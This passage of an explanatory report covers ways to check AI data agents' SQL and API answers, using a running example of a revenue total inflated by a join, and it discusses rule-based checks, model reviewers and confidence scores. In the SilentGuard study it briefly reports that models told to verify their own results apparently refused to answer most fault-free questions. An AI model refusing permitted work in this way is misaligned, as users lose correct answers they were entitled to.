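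A footer should help with errors that come from the choice of source. When the marketplace agent that Kolli and colleagues tested took revenue from an unofficial table, the figures looked right, but a footer would have named that table. It could also show that last month's data was incomplete, and readers with doubts can use it to find out whom to ask.

Anthropic says that the footer makes answers easier to judge but not more correct, and it has published no measurement of whether people catch more errors with it. The footer could help people catch errors, or it could make them trust wrong answers more. For example, the $500 revenue figure could come with a footer that accurately lists the official orders table, its owner in finance, and an update that morning. The sales manager would then have more reason to believe the wrong total.

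## Rule-based checks on queries and their results

The sales manager is unlikely to notice the wrong total, but simple software could find the fault in the join. A rule-based check tests a query, its data or its result against a fixed condition, without needing a model to judge whether the answer makes sense. It always gives the same verdict on the same input, and most of these checks need very little computation. Whether a check catches the error that turns $300 into $500 depends on which part of the calculation it examines.

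### Counting rows before and after a join

The orders table has two rows, and joining it to the items table produces four. Software that compares the two counts finds the fan-out immediately:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders;                -- 2

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders o
JOIN items i ON i.order_id = o.order_id;    -- 4
```

Extra rows aren't always a mistake. If the manager asked how many items the shop sold, four rows would be correct. A useful rule therefore flags a query only when a join repeats the rows of a table whose values the query then adds up or averages.

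Equal row counts don't prove that a join is safe, either. Suppose order 1 had two items, order 2 had one, and order 3, worth $50, had none. There would be three rows before the join and three after it, but the total would be $400 instead of $350, because the join repeats order 1 and drops order 3. Counting how often each order number appears after the join would reveal both faults.

Some data tools have a check like this built in. In pandas, a Python library for working with tables, a programmer can declare what kind of match a join should be. If the programmer declares the join of orders to items "one-to-one", pandas checks that each order number appears only once in each table, and the check fails because order 1 has three items. But a careful programmer would correctly declare it "one-to-many", and the join would pass.

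Such a check is hard to automate without annoying people. dplyr, a similar library for the R language, used to warn users whenever a row in the first table matched more than one row in the second. According to Tidyverse's *dplyr 1.1.1* (2023), the developers found that the warning appeared too often and limited it to many-to-many joins, where rows on both sides have several matches. The join behind the $500 figure no longer triggers the warning, because each item belongs to only one order.

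### Working out the grain before the query runs

Row-count checks depend on the current data, so they detect nothing if every order has only one item today. *Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) avoids this problem by working out the grain of a joined table from the table definitions alone. An order number identifies a row in the orders table, and an item number identifies one in the items table. Since an order can have several items, the joined table has one row per item. Adding up order amounts across those rows risks counting some of them more than once, whatever the tables contain today.

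Karayannidis gives a harder example with two sales tables. One records revenue by customer, sales channel and date, and the other records units sold by customer, product and date. When a query joins them on customer and date, it pairs every channel with every product. If a customer used three channels and bought four products in one day, the query counts that day's revenue four times and the units three times. The report still has one row per customer and date, as intended, so the error doesn't show in its shape. In a small test with one channel and one product, the totals are also correct.

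*Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) applies the same method to queries that AI agents write, so that software can check a query before running it. It also describes tables that keep every past version of a record. If a customer's details change mid-month, the customer appears twice, and a join to the sales table can count each sale twice.

These checks depend on people declaring what a row represents, because this can't be determined from column names. They are also weaker on joins that lose rows. Karayannidis's method can flag a join that might drop the app users who never started a feature, but it can't determine whether the join does, because that depends on which users appear in the second table.

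A company can write narrower grain rules for its own measures. One of Pillai's checks requires counts and averages of repair orders to use distinct order numbers, and treats a plain count of the line items as an error. As described, it doesn't cover sums, so a total like the manager's would need another rule.

Software can also write the SQL itself. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) describes a system in which a model chooses from approved measures and table connections, and fixed code turns the choice into a query. People mark whether following each connection can multiply rows. Where it can, the code totals each measure at its own grain before joining anything. In the shop example, the code would add up the orders first and return $300.

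Ai tested the system on 38 questions about an insurance database, running each three times. The system answered 37 of them correctly in all three runs, compared with 21 for a model that wrote SQL from the table structure. Across all 114 runs, the system gave no wrong answers and the model gave at least 29. The fixed code may not explain the whole difference, because only Ai's system received the approved definitions, and Ai developed it while inspecting the benchmark. The markings can also be wrong, because past data can't prove that orders never repeat, though a single order with two items would disprove it.

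### Looking for repeated rows in the result

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *Modular SQL*, check a query's output instead of its joins. Their software, ModularSQL, calculates a duplication ratio:

duplication ratio = (rows − distinct rows) / rows

ModularSQL flags queries that crash, return nothing, or return at least five times as many rows as distinct rows. For the last check, it computes the ratio of repeated rows to all rows and flags results at 0.80 or above. A query that returns 10 rows, only two of them distinct, has a ratio of (10 − 2) / 10, or 0.80. Lower ratios are more often legitimate, since two customers can share a name.

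BIRD's scorer ignores repeated rows, so Zhou and Lin rescored a text-to-SQL system's published answers to 1,532 BIRD questions with repeats counted. Accuracy fell by 5.81 to 6.79 points, depending on which of three open models the system used. Some of that fall may come from faulty reference queries, because BIRD's annotators also tend to leave out DISTINCT.

They then tested the detector on three systems. Precision here is the share of all alarms that were correct. Recall is the share of duplicate-row failures that the detector flagged. A duplicate-row failure is a query whose result matches the reference only if the scorer ignores repeated rows.

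| System | Queries flagged | Precision | Recall on duplicate-row failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEye-SQL with Qwen3-Coder | 77 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| DAIL-SQL with GPT-4 | 271 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 555 | 0.99 | 0.35 |

The precision for GPT-3.5-turbo is high mostly because 514 of its 555 flagged queries had crashed or returned nothing, and all of those were wrong. Flags based on the duplication ratio were correct 80% to 88% of the time.

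ModularSQL also tries to repair the queries it flags, by asking a model to choose another candidate query and by adding DISTINCT. It removes an unnecessary DISTINCT from some other queries. On DeepEye-SQL, these changes raised accuracy from 65.86% to 67.75% when the scorer counted duplicates, a gain of 29 queries. Adding DISTINCT was the most useful repair, correcting 30 queries but breaking eight.

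The detector would miss the manager's wrong total. The output is a single row containing $500, so the duplication ratio is zero. Even if it examined the joined table, it would find four different rows, because each has a different item. If it compared only the order numbers and amounts, two of the four rows would be repeats, and the ratio would be 0.50, still below the threshold. Zhou and Lin say that errors with normal-looking output are outside the method's scope. This limit excludes most wrong totals, because adding up the rows removes the duplicates the detector looks for.

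### Warning signs in the query

SQLens, built by Gong and colleagues, looks for a wider range of problems. It has nine checks that use the database and the query text, without a model. The researchers ran them on BIRD queries that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had written in several text-to-SQL systems. The table gives the main results for CHESS, the most accurate of those systems. About 32% of its queries were wrong, so a check that flagged queries at random would have a precision of about 32%.

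| Warning sign | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The result is empty, or a column contains only zeros or only blanks | 98% | 13% |
| A filter matches no rows | 81% | 11% |
| Another table has the same columns as one in the query | 63% | 6% |
| The query joins more tables than it needs | 55% | 9% |
| A filter value also appears in a column that fits the question better | 39% | 6% |
| The join uses columns that the database doesn't link | 100% | 0.4% |

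The other three checks found only two wrong queries between them. The most useful check flags empty results and columns of zeros or blanks, which a person would be fairly likely to question anyway. The check for values that appear in several columns did little better than chance.

The rule about unnecessary tables catches the $500 query. SQLens lists the columns that the query uses outside its join conditions and finds the fewest tables that contain them. The manager's query uses only the order amount, which is in the orders table, so the rule flags the join to items. It would also flag a harmless join that adds no rows, which helps explain the rule's low precision.

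The rule would miss the same error if the question changed slightly. Suppose the manager wants revenue from orders that include lighting, and both the lamp and the bulb in order 1 count as lighting. A query that joins the tables and filters by category returns $200 instead of $100, because order 1 still appears twice after the join. The rule doesn't flag this query because it needs the items table.

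Gong and colleagues combined the nine checks with five signals from a language model. Together they flagged about 45% of CHESS's wrong queries, and about 53% of the alarms were right. When a model used the alarms to revise the queries, it fixed 40 wrong queries and broke 12 correct ones, which raised accuracy from 67.9% to 69.7%.

### Checking each step of an analysis

A data agent may take dozens of steps before it answers, and free-form code is hard to check automatically. RADAR, a system by Yan and colleagues, therefore limits the agent to eight typed operations, each with a fixed set of inputs. "Probe" lists the values in a column, "Query" runs SQL on named tables, and "Answer" submits a result of a stated type. The other operations find files, load and combine tables, and run commands or Python code. RADAR records what each step used and produced, so it can compare later steps with what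 the agent has already found.

RADAR's rule against joins without a matching condition stopped the join that turned two top-five rankings into 25 rows. The rule wouldn't stop the $500 query, because that query correctly matches items to orders by order number.

The rule for filter values needs a complete list of the column, since a value missing from a partial list could appear further down. Let *L* be the list of values that Probe returned for a column, *d* the number of different non-blank values in the column, and *τ* the most values that Probe can list. RADAR treats the list as complete only if:

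0 < *d* ≤ *τ* and |*L*| = |set(*L*)| = *d*

In words, the column has at least one value and no more than the limit, and the list contains each value exactly once.

Even a complete list can cause a false alarm. If the manager asks how many orders came from Brazil and there were none, "Brazil" won't be on the list of countries, so the check will reject a correct filter. RADAR returns the stored values with the rejection, which should help the agent conclude that the answer is zero. The opposite mistake is harder to catch, because a query that filters for "furniture" when the manager asked about lighting uses a real value and passes.

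Silent errors fell from 405 with DS-STAR to 289 with RADAR over the 1,054 tasks in the audit of DS-STAR, and tasks with no answer fell from 84 to 24. Wrong transformations, including bad joins, fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%. Wrong scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% and remained the most common kind of silent error. A bad join often leaves evidence in the row counts, but choosing the wrong file or group of customers may leave none.

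The checks accounted for only part of the improvement. When Yan and colleagues turned off the checks, the feedback from them and the automatic repairs, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they instead removed the initial search through the files, which gives the agent evidence about what the files contain, silent errors rose to 409. RADAR answered 80.6% of DABStep's easy questions correctly, compared with 86.1% for DS-STAR, although it more than doubled accuracy on the hard ones.

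### Checking whether the question has one answer

Some errors begin before the agent writes any SQL, because the question has two meanings or the database can't answer it. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) describes QueryProof, which uses written definitions to detect both problems. If "revenue" matches two defined measures, the agent asks which one the user means, but it continues if the user asks for "gross revenue", which matches only one. It declines questions about periods the data doesn't cover.

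After running a query, QueryProof checks whether the query applied the required filters and the right dates, and whether the result is empty or contains impossible values. The $500 total would pass all these checks, since it is a plausible positive number and the query needed no filter.

Lee tested QueryProof on 80 questions about invented companies and measured *false success*, the share of returned answers that were wrong or that the agent shouldn't have given. False success was 75.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model that received only a direct prompt, and 35.1% (13 of 37 answers) for QueryProof, which used a 7-billion-parameter model. Those 13 answers were all to questions that QueryProof should have clarified or declined. Its other 24 answers were correct, but it left 16 of the 40 answerable questions unanswered.

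QueryProof and the larger model each got half of the 32 standard questions right. QueryProof did better mainly on questions where the database had changed or the right response wasn't a number. It correctly answered all eight questions affected by a renamed or retired column, while the larger model failed all eight. Rules suit these questions well because software can look up whether a column is still in use.

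The checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but they were much less reliable at catching errors. In two earlier rounds of testing, 14 of 86 answers that passed the checks (16.3%) and 8 of 24 (33.3%) were wrong.

The size of QueryProof's advantage is uncertain. The larger model didn't receive the definitions, and Lee didn't test each part of QueryProof separately. The 80 questions came from only 10 templates, and when Lee allowed for this, the gain in overall accuracy was no longer statistically clear. Lee also found phrases in the agent's list of synonyms that could only have come from the test questions. Lee removed them before the test, but warns that earlier design decisions may still have benefited from them.

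### Checking what another system returns

Many agents get their data through an API, an interface that lets one program request information from another. An API can return the wrong data without reporting an error. Suppose the shop's order service holds 10 orders from January, six of them paid. The agent asks for the number of paid orders but gets the filter's name slightly wrong. The service ignores the filter, counts all 10 orders and reports success.

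Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found failures like this in 11 of 15 public research APIs. One count was 691 times too large. Nothing in the response itself marks the failure, so their system, SilentGuard, sends further requests and tests an *invariant*, a property that must hold if the service works correctly:

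*N*(January and paid) + *N*(January and not paid) = *N*(January)

*N* is the number of orders the service returns. With a working filter, 6 + 4 = 10. If the service ignores the filter, it returns 10 orders each time, and the sum is 20 instead of 10.

Dip and colleagues tested agents on a simulated catalogue whose API had faults of this kind. The table shows the results for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 under four approaches: no check, an instruction to the agent to run the check itself, a warning from the software, and SilentGuard, which withholds any value that fails the check twice.

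| | No check | Model checks for itself | Software warns | SilentGuard withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, wrong with a fault | 89.4% | 2.5% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, wrong with a fault | 62.3% | 3.9% | 53.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, wrong with a fault | 59.0% | 6.9% | 63.2% | 1.4% |
| Average of all three, correct with no fault | 92.1% | 20.4% | 71.8% | 98.1% |

When the models had to check for themselves, they gave wrong answers in only 4.5% of faulty runs on average. But their accuracy on runs with no fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because they refused to answer most of the time. Warnings worked well for Sol but poorly for the other two, which often reported the number anyway. A rule therefore needs a reliable way to raise warnings and software that acts on them.

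Withholding a number prevents a wrong answer but doesn't provide the correct one. Across seven open models, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers in faulty runs from 74.0% to 1.7%, but correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. Combining the results, Dip and colleagues estimated that if a quarter of runs had a fault, agents without a check would answer 90% of the questions, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% of the questions, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong.

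The system did worse on six kinds of fault that the researchers invented after finishing it. In tests of the software without a model, it reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%. One invented service matched word stems instead of whole words and made the same mistake in every count, so the totals still added up. The check raised no alarm in 36 tasks, even though 32 of the answers were wrong.

Blank values can cause false alarms. If one order is marked as paid and another has a blank status, a database may count one paid order, no unpaid orders and two orders in total. A check that the paid and unpaid counts add up to the total would then fail, even though the count of paid orders is correct.

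The same kind of test wouldn't catch the manager's $500, even if it compared sums instead of counts. In the joined table, orders under $150 contribute $300 and the rest contribute $200, which adds up to $500. The fan-out inflates both the parts and the total, so the invariant still holds.

### When every check passes

Some answers get through without a completed check. RADAR skips a check when it lacks the necessary observations, and Ai's system lets a query through when its final checks are inconclusive. A company that logs only failures can't tell how many of its answers the software checked.

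Even if every check runs, a well-formed query that answers the wrong question can pass, because the checks detect only broken rules. If the manager wants revenue after refunds, a query that returns the full $300 is wrong, but it repeats no rows, uses no unnecessary table and contains no invalid filter value. The software could reject it only if it had a rule that revenue means revenue after refunds. QueryProof would prompt for clarification if it had both definitions on file, but would go ahead if it had only one.

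The courier task on Argo-Bench is a larger example. In most runs, the agent accurately counted the location reports in the database instead of those the app had sent, so checks for duplicates, bad joins or ignored filters would have found nothing wrong. A rule could have caught the error only if someone had recorded that the database doesn't keep every report.

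## Using a model to check an answer

Software with fixed rules can find repeated rows, but it can't work out what the manager meant. A language model can read the question and the query together and may notice that they don't match. The simplest design, a *direct critique*, gives a model the question, the table structure and the query, and asks whether the query is correct. The model has no correct answer to compare against, so its verdict depends on how it interprets the question.

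*Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) compared a direct critique with two more elaborate designs on queries from three public benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did all the checking, in a fresh session that didn't include the work behind the query. The direct critique caught only 22.5% of the wrong queries and rejected 6.2% of the correct ones.

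### Translating the query back into a question

*Round-trip critique* has two steps. First, a model sees the query and the table structure, but not the original question, and writes the question that the query would answer. Then, in a separate call, the model compares the two questions and scores their agreement from 1 to 5. Alrashed and colleagues reject a query that scores below 4. They hide the original question in the first step because a model that knows what the manager asked might read that meaning into a faulty query.

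A careful translation of the query that returns $500 would be "What is the total of the order amounts, counting each order once for every item in it?" This differs from "What was our revenue?", so the query should fail the check. A looser translation, such as "What is the total amount of all orders that have items?", could easily pass. The method finds the fan-out only if the translation describes what the join does to the sum. A reversed comparison operator or a misplaced "not" should be easier to find, because it changes the wording of the translated question.

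### Testing the query on an invented database

*Synthetic execution* is like a software test written for a single question. The model receives the question and the table structure, but not the query. It generates a small database and the answer expected from that data. It can choose the answer first and build data to fit, or build the data first and work out the answer. Software then runs the query on this database and rejects the query if the result differs from the expected answer. Alrashed and colleagues reason that a model can answer a question about a few rows more reliably than it can write flawless SQL.

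Suppose the model writes a test using the shop's two orders and their four items, with an expected revenue of $300. The faulty query returns $500, so the software rejects it. If the test data instead has one item per order, the same query returns $300 and passes. The model can add awkward cases such as duplicates and blanks, but it may not include the case that exposes the error.

| Method | Wrong queries caught | Correct queries rejected | Average time |
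|---|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 22.5% | 6.2% | 8 seconds |
| Round-trip critique | 34.2% | 15.8% | 41 seconds |
| Synthetic execution | 40.5% | 16.9% | 51 seconds |
| Round-trip and synthetic, both must accept | 59.8% | 30.5% | Over 90 seconds |
| All three must accept | 63.6% | 32.6% | Over 90 seconds |

Round-trip critique and synthetic execution missed errors almost independently, even though the same model ran both. Alone, round-trip critique let through 65.8% of the wrong queries and synthetic execution let through 59.5%. If their misses were independent, the two together would let through about 39% (0.658 × 0.595), close to the measured 40.2%. But their false alarms were also mostly on different queries, so together they rejected almost a third of the correct ones.

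Some of those rejections were justified, because the benchmarks' reference queries were wrong. Synthetic execution rejected 1,067 reference queries. The researchers examined 90 of them and found that in 63 cases the query was faulty or the question was ambiguous. One question asked how many acres had burned in North Carolina, but the reference query filtered for New York. Another reference query counted the cities in a Virginia county without removing duplicates. It gave the right number for that county, but for another county in the data it would have returned 36 cities instead of 16.

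The checker's rejections of reference queries were most reliable when it accepted a model's query for the same question. In 43 of 45 such cases, the reference or the question was at fault, compared with 20 of 45 cases where it rejected both queries. Allowing for these faults, Alrashed and colleagues estimate that synthetic execution rejects about 4% of correct queries instead of 17%, and catches about 59% of wrong ones instead of 40%. Both estimates depend on the researchers' own reading of those 90 queries.

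### Training a model to recognise errors

Hong and colleagues trained a small model, ErrorLLM, only to detect errors in queries. They tested it on GPT-4o's queries for the BIRD benchmark, where database error messages had exposed only 2.95% of the errors.

ErrorLLM is a model that checks database queries for errors. It receives the question, the tables and columns that the question seems to refer to, the query broken into its parts, and the result of running it. It can output only a set of codes, one for each of 12 types of error and one for "no error". Some of its training examples are correct queries that were damaged in known ways, such as by removing a table, and kept only if their results changed. Others are real mistakes that a model explained and repaired, and these explanations were accepted only if the repaired query returned the right result.

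ErrorLLM had a precision of 80.12% and a recall of 76.22% on the same GPT-4o queries. The F1 score combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 78.12%. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Flagging only the queries that fail to run has perfect precision, but its F1 is 5.7% because it misses almost all the incorrect queries.

ErrorLLM found 516 of the 677 wrong queries and also flagged about 128 of the 857 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 15%. One of its error types is an unnecessary table, which would fit the $500 query. But Hong and colleagues trained it on other questions from BIRD, so it might do worse on a company's own tables.

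### Changing the question

*Metamorphic testing* changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the output, then looks for that effect. *MT-Teql* (2020), an early application to text-to-SQL, explains the idea with the sine function. A programmer can test a sine calculator without knowing the sine of any angle, because sin(*x*) must equal sin(π − *x*).

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated SQL Queries through Metamorphic Prompting*, give an example in which a user asks for all customers who placed orders in 2024. The model writes a query that looks for the date "2024", but the database stores full dates, so the query returns nobody. Their system, MRSQLGen, then gives the model changed versions of the question:

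| Changed question | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Orders placed in May 2024 | Only customers on the original list | Two customers, neither on it |
| Orders placed in 2023 or 2024 | At least the customers on the original list | Four customers, which fits an empty original list |
| The same question, with instructions to work in steps | The same list | Four customers instead of none |

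Two of the three expectations fail, which suggests that the original query is wrong. But a mismatch doesn't show which query is wrong, since the model may have misread the changed question instead. MRSQLGen therefore raises an alarm only if more than 80% of the expectations fail, so two failures out of three aren't enough to flag this query. Raising an alarm at the first failure increased recall on GPT-4o's BIRD queries from 69% to 87%, but lowered precision from 70% to 49%.

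For the shop's revenue, a useful change would be "Add up the order amounts, counting each order once." If the model now leaves out the items table, it gets $300, which doesn't match the earlier $500. If it joins the tables again, both answers are $500 and the error goes unnoticed. This method detects only inconsistent answers, so it misses a mistake that the model makes every time.

*Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SQLHD, which applies 17 kinds of change in two stages. It first checks whether the model chooses suitable tables and columns for each version of the question, then whether the results relate to each other as expected. F1 ranged from 69.36% to 82.76% across older models and several sets of questions. Recall was 82% to 98%, but precision was 55% to 72%, so at least a quarter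 of the alarms were false. These figures are uncertain because the paper defines precision and recall for correct queries but discusses them as if they measured how well errors were detected.

### Self-review and review by another model

Models are poor at finding errors in their own queries. In Hong and colleagues' tests, a method that relied on GPT-4o to detect its own errors flagged 29% of its wrong queries and about 25% of its correct ones, which is little better than flagging queries at random. Lin and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts on its own queries with those of the newer GPT-5.1:

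| Checker of GPT-4o's queries | Spider: recall | Spider: precision | BIRD: recall | BIRD: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 36% | 35% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 72% | 45% | 60% |
| MRSQLGen | 56% | 78% | 69% | 70% |

GPT-5.1 found more errors, but it is both a different model and a stronger one, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped. A strong checker can also flag too many correct answers. GPT-5.1 caught every wrong Spider query by CodeLlama, a weaker model, but only 26% of the CodeLlama queries it flagged were wrong.

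Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, studied these effects using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The reviewer was the same Claude model in a fresh session, GPT-5.4 or one of two Gemini models. Software matched each reviewer's findings to the planted errors.

Two Claude reviews found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85 (56.7%). The advantage may come mostly from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The 56.7% figure also uses the best of three Claude runs, and across all the runs mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors.

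The two models also missed many of the same errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, for a combined total of 85. If their findings had been independent, the total would have been about 96. Song cites research on more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger, more accurate models made more similar errors, which is a reason not to treat agreement between two leading models as strong evidence.

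Using a different model didn't clearly help with code. On the ten Python programs, Claude's fresh reviews found 37% of the planted errors with a precision of 47%, and GPT-5.4's found 40% with a precision of 36%. Some of the false alarms may have been real faults, since the software counted any fault that nobody had planted as a reviewer's mistake. On the tutorials, by contrast, every outside reviewer scored higher than Claude. Missing features were hard to find. Claude caught 19% of them and GPT-5.4 caught 21%. In the security study by Bai and colleagues, reviewing agents also let through repairs that lacked a necessary protection.

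An outside reviewer can also introduce its own mistakes. Song's software attributed 187 of 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in 136 of those, the reviewer objected to a feature or tool as if it didn't exist.

Starting a new session is simpler than adding another model. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that Claude's review had an F1 of 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session where it had done the work. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, so the main lesson is that asking the same session to check again doesn't help.

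Rosidi (2026), in *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, gave a version of GPT-5.6 its own answers, told it that the numbers were going to executives, and asked it to verify everything. In one review, the model corrected a row count but approved a backwards conclusion. In another, it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

In *adversarial review*, the reviewer's job is to attack an answer instead of confirming it. Anthropic's data team has a Claude reviewer challenge every assumption behind a draft answer. This raised accuracy on the team's test questions by 6%, but used 32% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) and took 72% longer. If the gain was six percentage points and brought accuracy up to the team's usual 95%, it cut wrong answers from 11 in 100 to 5. When the team switched to a cheaper reviewer to save time, most of the gain disappeared and the system was hardly any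 faster. In Song's experiment, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash also did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

*Hallucination Detection in Structured Query Generation via LLM Self-Debating* (2025) has a model debate with itself about whether a query is wrong. This improved F1 by 5% to 10% in relative terms over simply asking a model for a verdict, and by much more for one small model.

### When the checker doesn't know the definition

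Suppose the shop defines revenue as sales minus refunds. With $300 in sales and $40 in refunds, the right answer is $260, but an agent that hasn't been given this definition reports $300.

A checker that also hasn't seen the shop's definition of revenue has no basis for flagging the query. In a direct critique, adding up the orders looks like a sensible way to calculate revenue. Round-trip critique translates the query as "What is the total value of all orders?", which seems to match the original question. In synthetic execution, the model works out the expected answer without subtracting refunds, so the query passes the test. Rewording the question leads to the same $300, and a reviewer from another company has no more information about this shop than the first model. Any of these checkers could find the mistake if its instructions included the definition.

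In Rosidi's test, the model was asked for the average delivery time and answered 2.6 days, counting from the day each parcel shipped. Counting from the day the customer ordered gives 6.09 days, which Rosidi treats as the right answer, though someone assessing the courier company might want the 2.6-day figure. Both calculations are correct, so a checker has to know which period the business means.

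Changing the model is probably a poor substitute for supplying this knowledge. In the test by Rumiantsau and Fokeev, written definitions made far more difference than the choice among three models from two companies, though similar scores don't prove that the models failed on the same questions. In the courier task on Argo-Bench, 29 of the 47 runs produced the same wrong count for January, which is direct evidence of a shared mistake. If one of those agents had checked another's answer by repeating the work, it would probably have confirmed the error.

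### How many alarms are right

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when wrong answers are rare. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers and 5% of them are wrong. A detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

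Only 40 of the 135 flagged answers (about 30%) are wrong, and someone has to review all 135 to find them. The detector is still useful, because only 10 of the 865 unflagged answers (1.2%) are wrong.

If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, then:

precision = *re* / (*re* + *f*(1 − *e*))

If 30% of the agent's answers were wrong, the same detector would have a precision of 77%. Benchmark results can therefore make a detector look more precise than it would be at a company whose agent is more accurate. About 44% of the queries in ErrorLLM's test were wrong. The table shows what would happen to some of the detectors if only 5% of answers were wrong and their other rates stayed the same.

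| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision with 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alrashed and colleagues, all three checks | 64% | 33% | 9% |
| ErrorLLM | 76% | 15% | 21% |
| Synthetic execution, adjusted for faulty references | 59% | 4% | 42% |

Synthetic execution has the lowest recall of the three but by far the highest precision, because it rejects few correct queries. When errors are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision more than finding a few extra errors does. These figures may be optimistic, since a more accurate agent's mistakes are probably harder to detect.

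False alarms do more damage if the system acts on them automatically. Hong and colleagues applied the same self-correction method to queries from two systems. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on BIRD from 55.9% to 58.2%, but lowered the accuracy of OpenSearch-SQL, a stronger system, from 71.4% to 61.3%. OpenSearch-SQL had more correct queries that self-correction could spoil.

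## Confidence scores and declining to answer

A system can withhold an answer that it judges may be wrong, instead of rewriting it. This is called *abstention*, and it requires a confidence score for each answer and a threshold below which the system declines to answer.

### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model writes a query one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole query, but this penalises long queries. Researchers therefore often use a geometric mean. For a query of *L* tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>L</sub>:

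score = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>L</sub>)<sup>1/L</sup>

The geometric mean of the token probabilities can be high even when one important token is doubtful. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.30, the score is 0.93, even if the doubtful token determines which table to join. Using the lowest probability instead gives 0.30. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, describes a third option, which gives more weight to joins and filters than to formatting.

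All these scores measure how likely the model was to write the query, and a likely query can be wrong. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025) gives an example where the task is to add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. CodeLlama 7B, a small model, gave a higher probability to a program that used the odd positions than to a correct one.

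A simpler source is the model's stated confidence. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) had GPT-4o-mini review its own queries, revise them if necessary and state its confidence. It gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 99% of the revised queries, but only 46.8% of them were right.

The model's internal states are a third source. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Ribeiro and Devanbu recorded these numbers for pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect, and looked for the main direction in which the two programs in each pair differed. A new program's score is its position along that direction. This method needs access to the numbers inside the model, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

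The fourth source, agreement among repeated samples, needs no such access. The system asks the model the same question many times and measures how often the answers match.

### How a wrong total can score 0.70

In Liu and colleagues' study of Spider-Realistic, a model writes 50 queries for each question, with enough randomness that they can differ. Software runs the queries and groups the ones that return equal results. The system answers with a query from the largest group, and the confidence score is that group's share of the usable queries.

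Suppose the manager asks for revenue and the 50 queries give these results:

| Result | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 35 | 0.70 |
| $300 | 12 | 0.24 |
| $150 | 3 | 0.06 |

The bad join produces the most common answer, so the system reports $500 with a score of 0.70. The manager receives this wrong total if the threshold is 0.60, but the system declines to answer if it is 0.75. If the model had been less consistent, with 20 queries returning $500 and 18 returning $300, the score would have been 0.40 and the system would have declined at either threshold.

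Measuring agreement therefore catches questions the model answers inconsistently, but misses a misreading it repeats. If the shop defines revenue after refunds and the model doesn't know this, all 50 queries may return $300, and the wrong answer would then get a perfect score of 1.00.

The score also depends on the data. If every order had only one item, the queries with the bad join would return the correct $300, just as the 12 sound ones do. The software would put all 47 in one group and give it a score of 0.94, even though most of them contain the bad join.

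### Calibration and AUROC

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the answers are right. About 80% of the answers that score 0.80 should be correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the share of right answers.

Models are often badly overconfident. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open-weight models on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. Average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while the error rate ranged from 3% on the easiest dataset to 80% on the hardest. The models were most overconfident on the tasks they got wrong most often.

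A confidence score can help someone decide which answers to withhold only if it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Calibration alone doesn't ensure this. If an agent is right 55% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.55, the score is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

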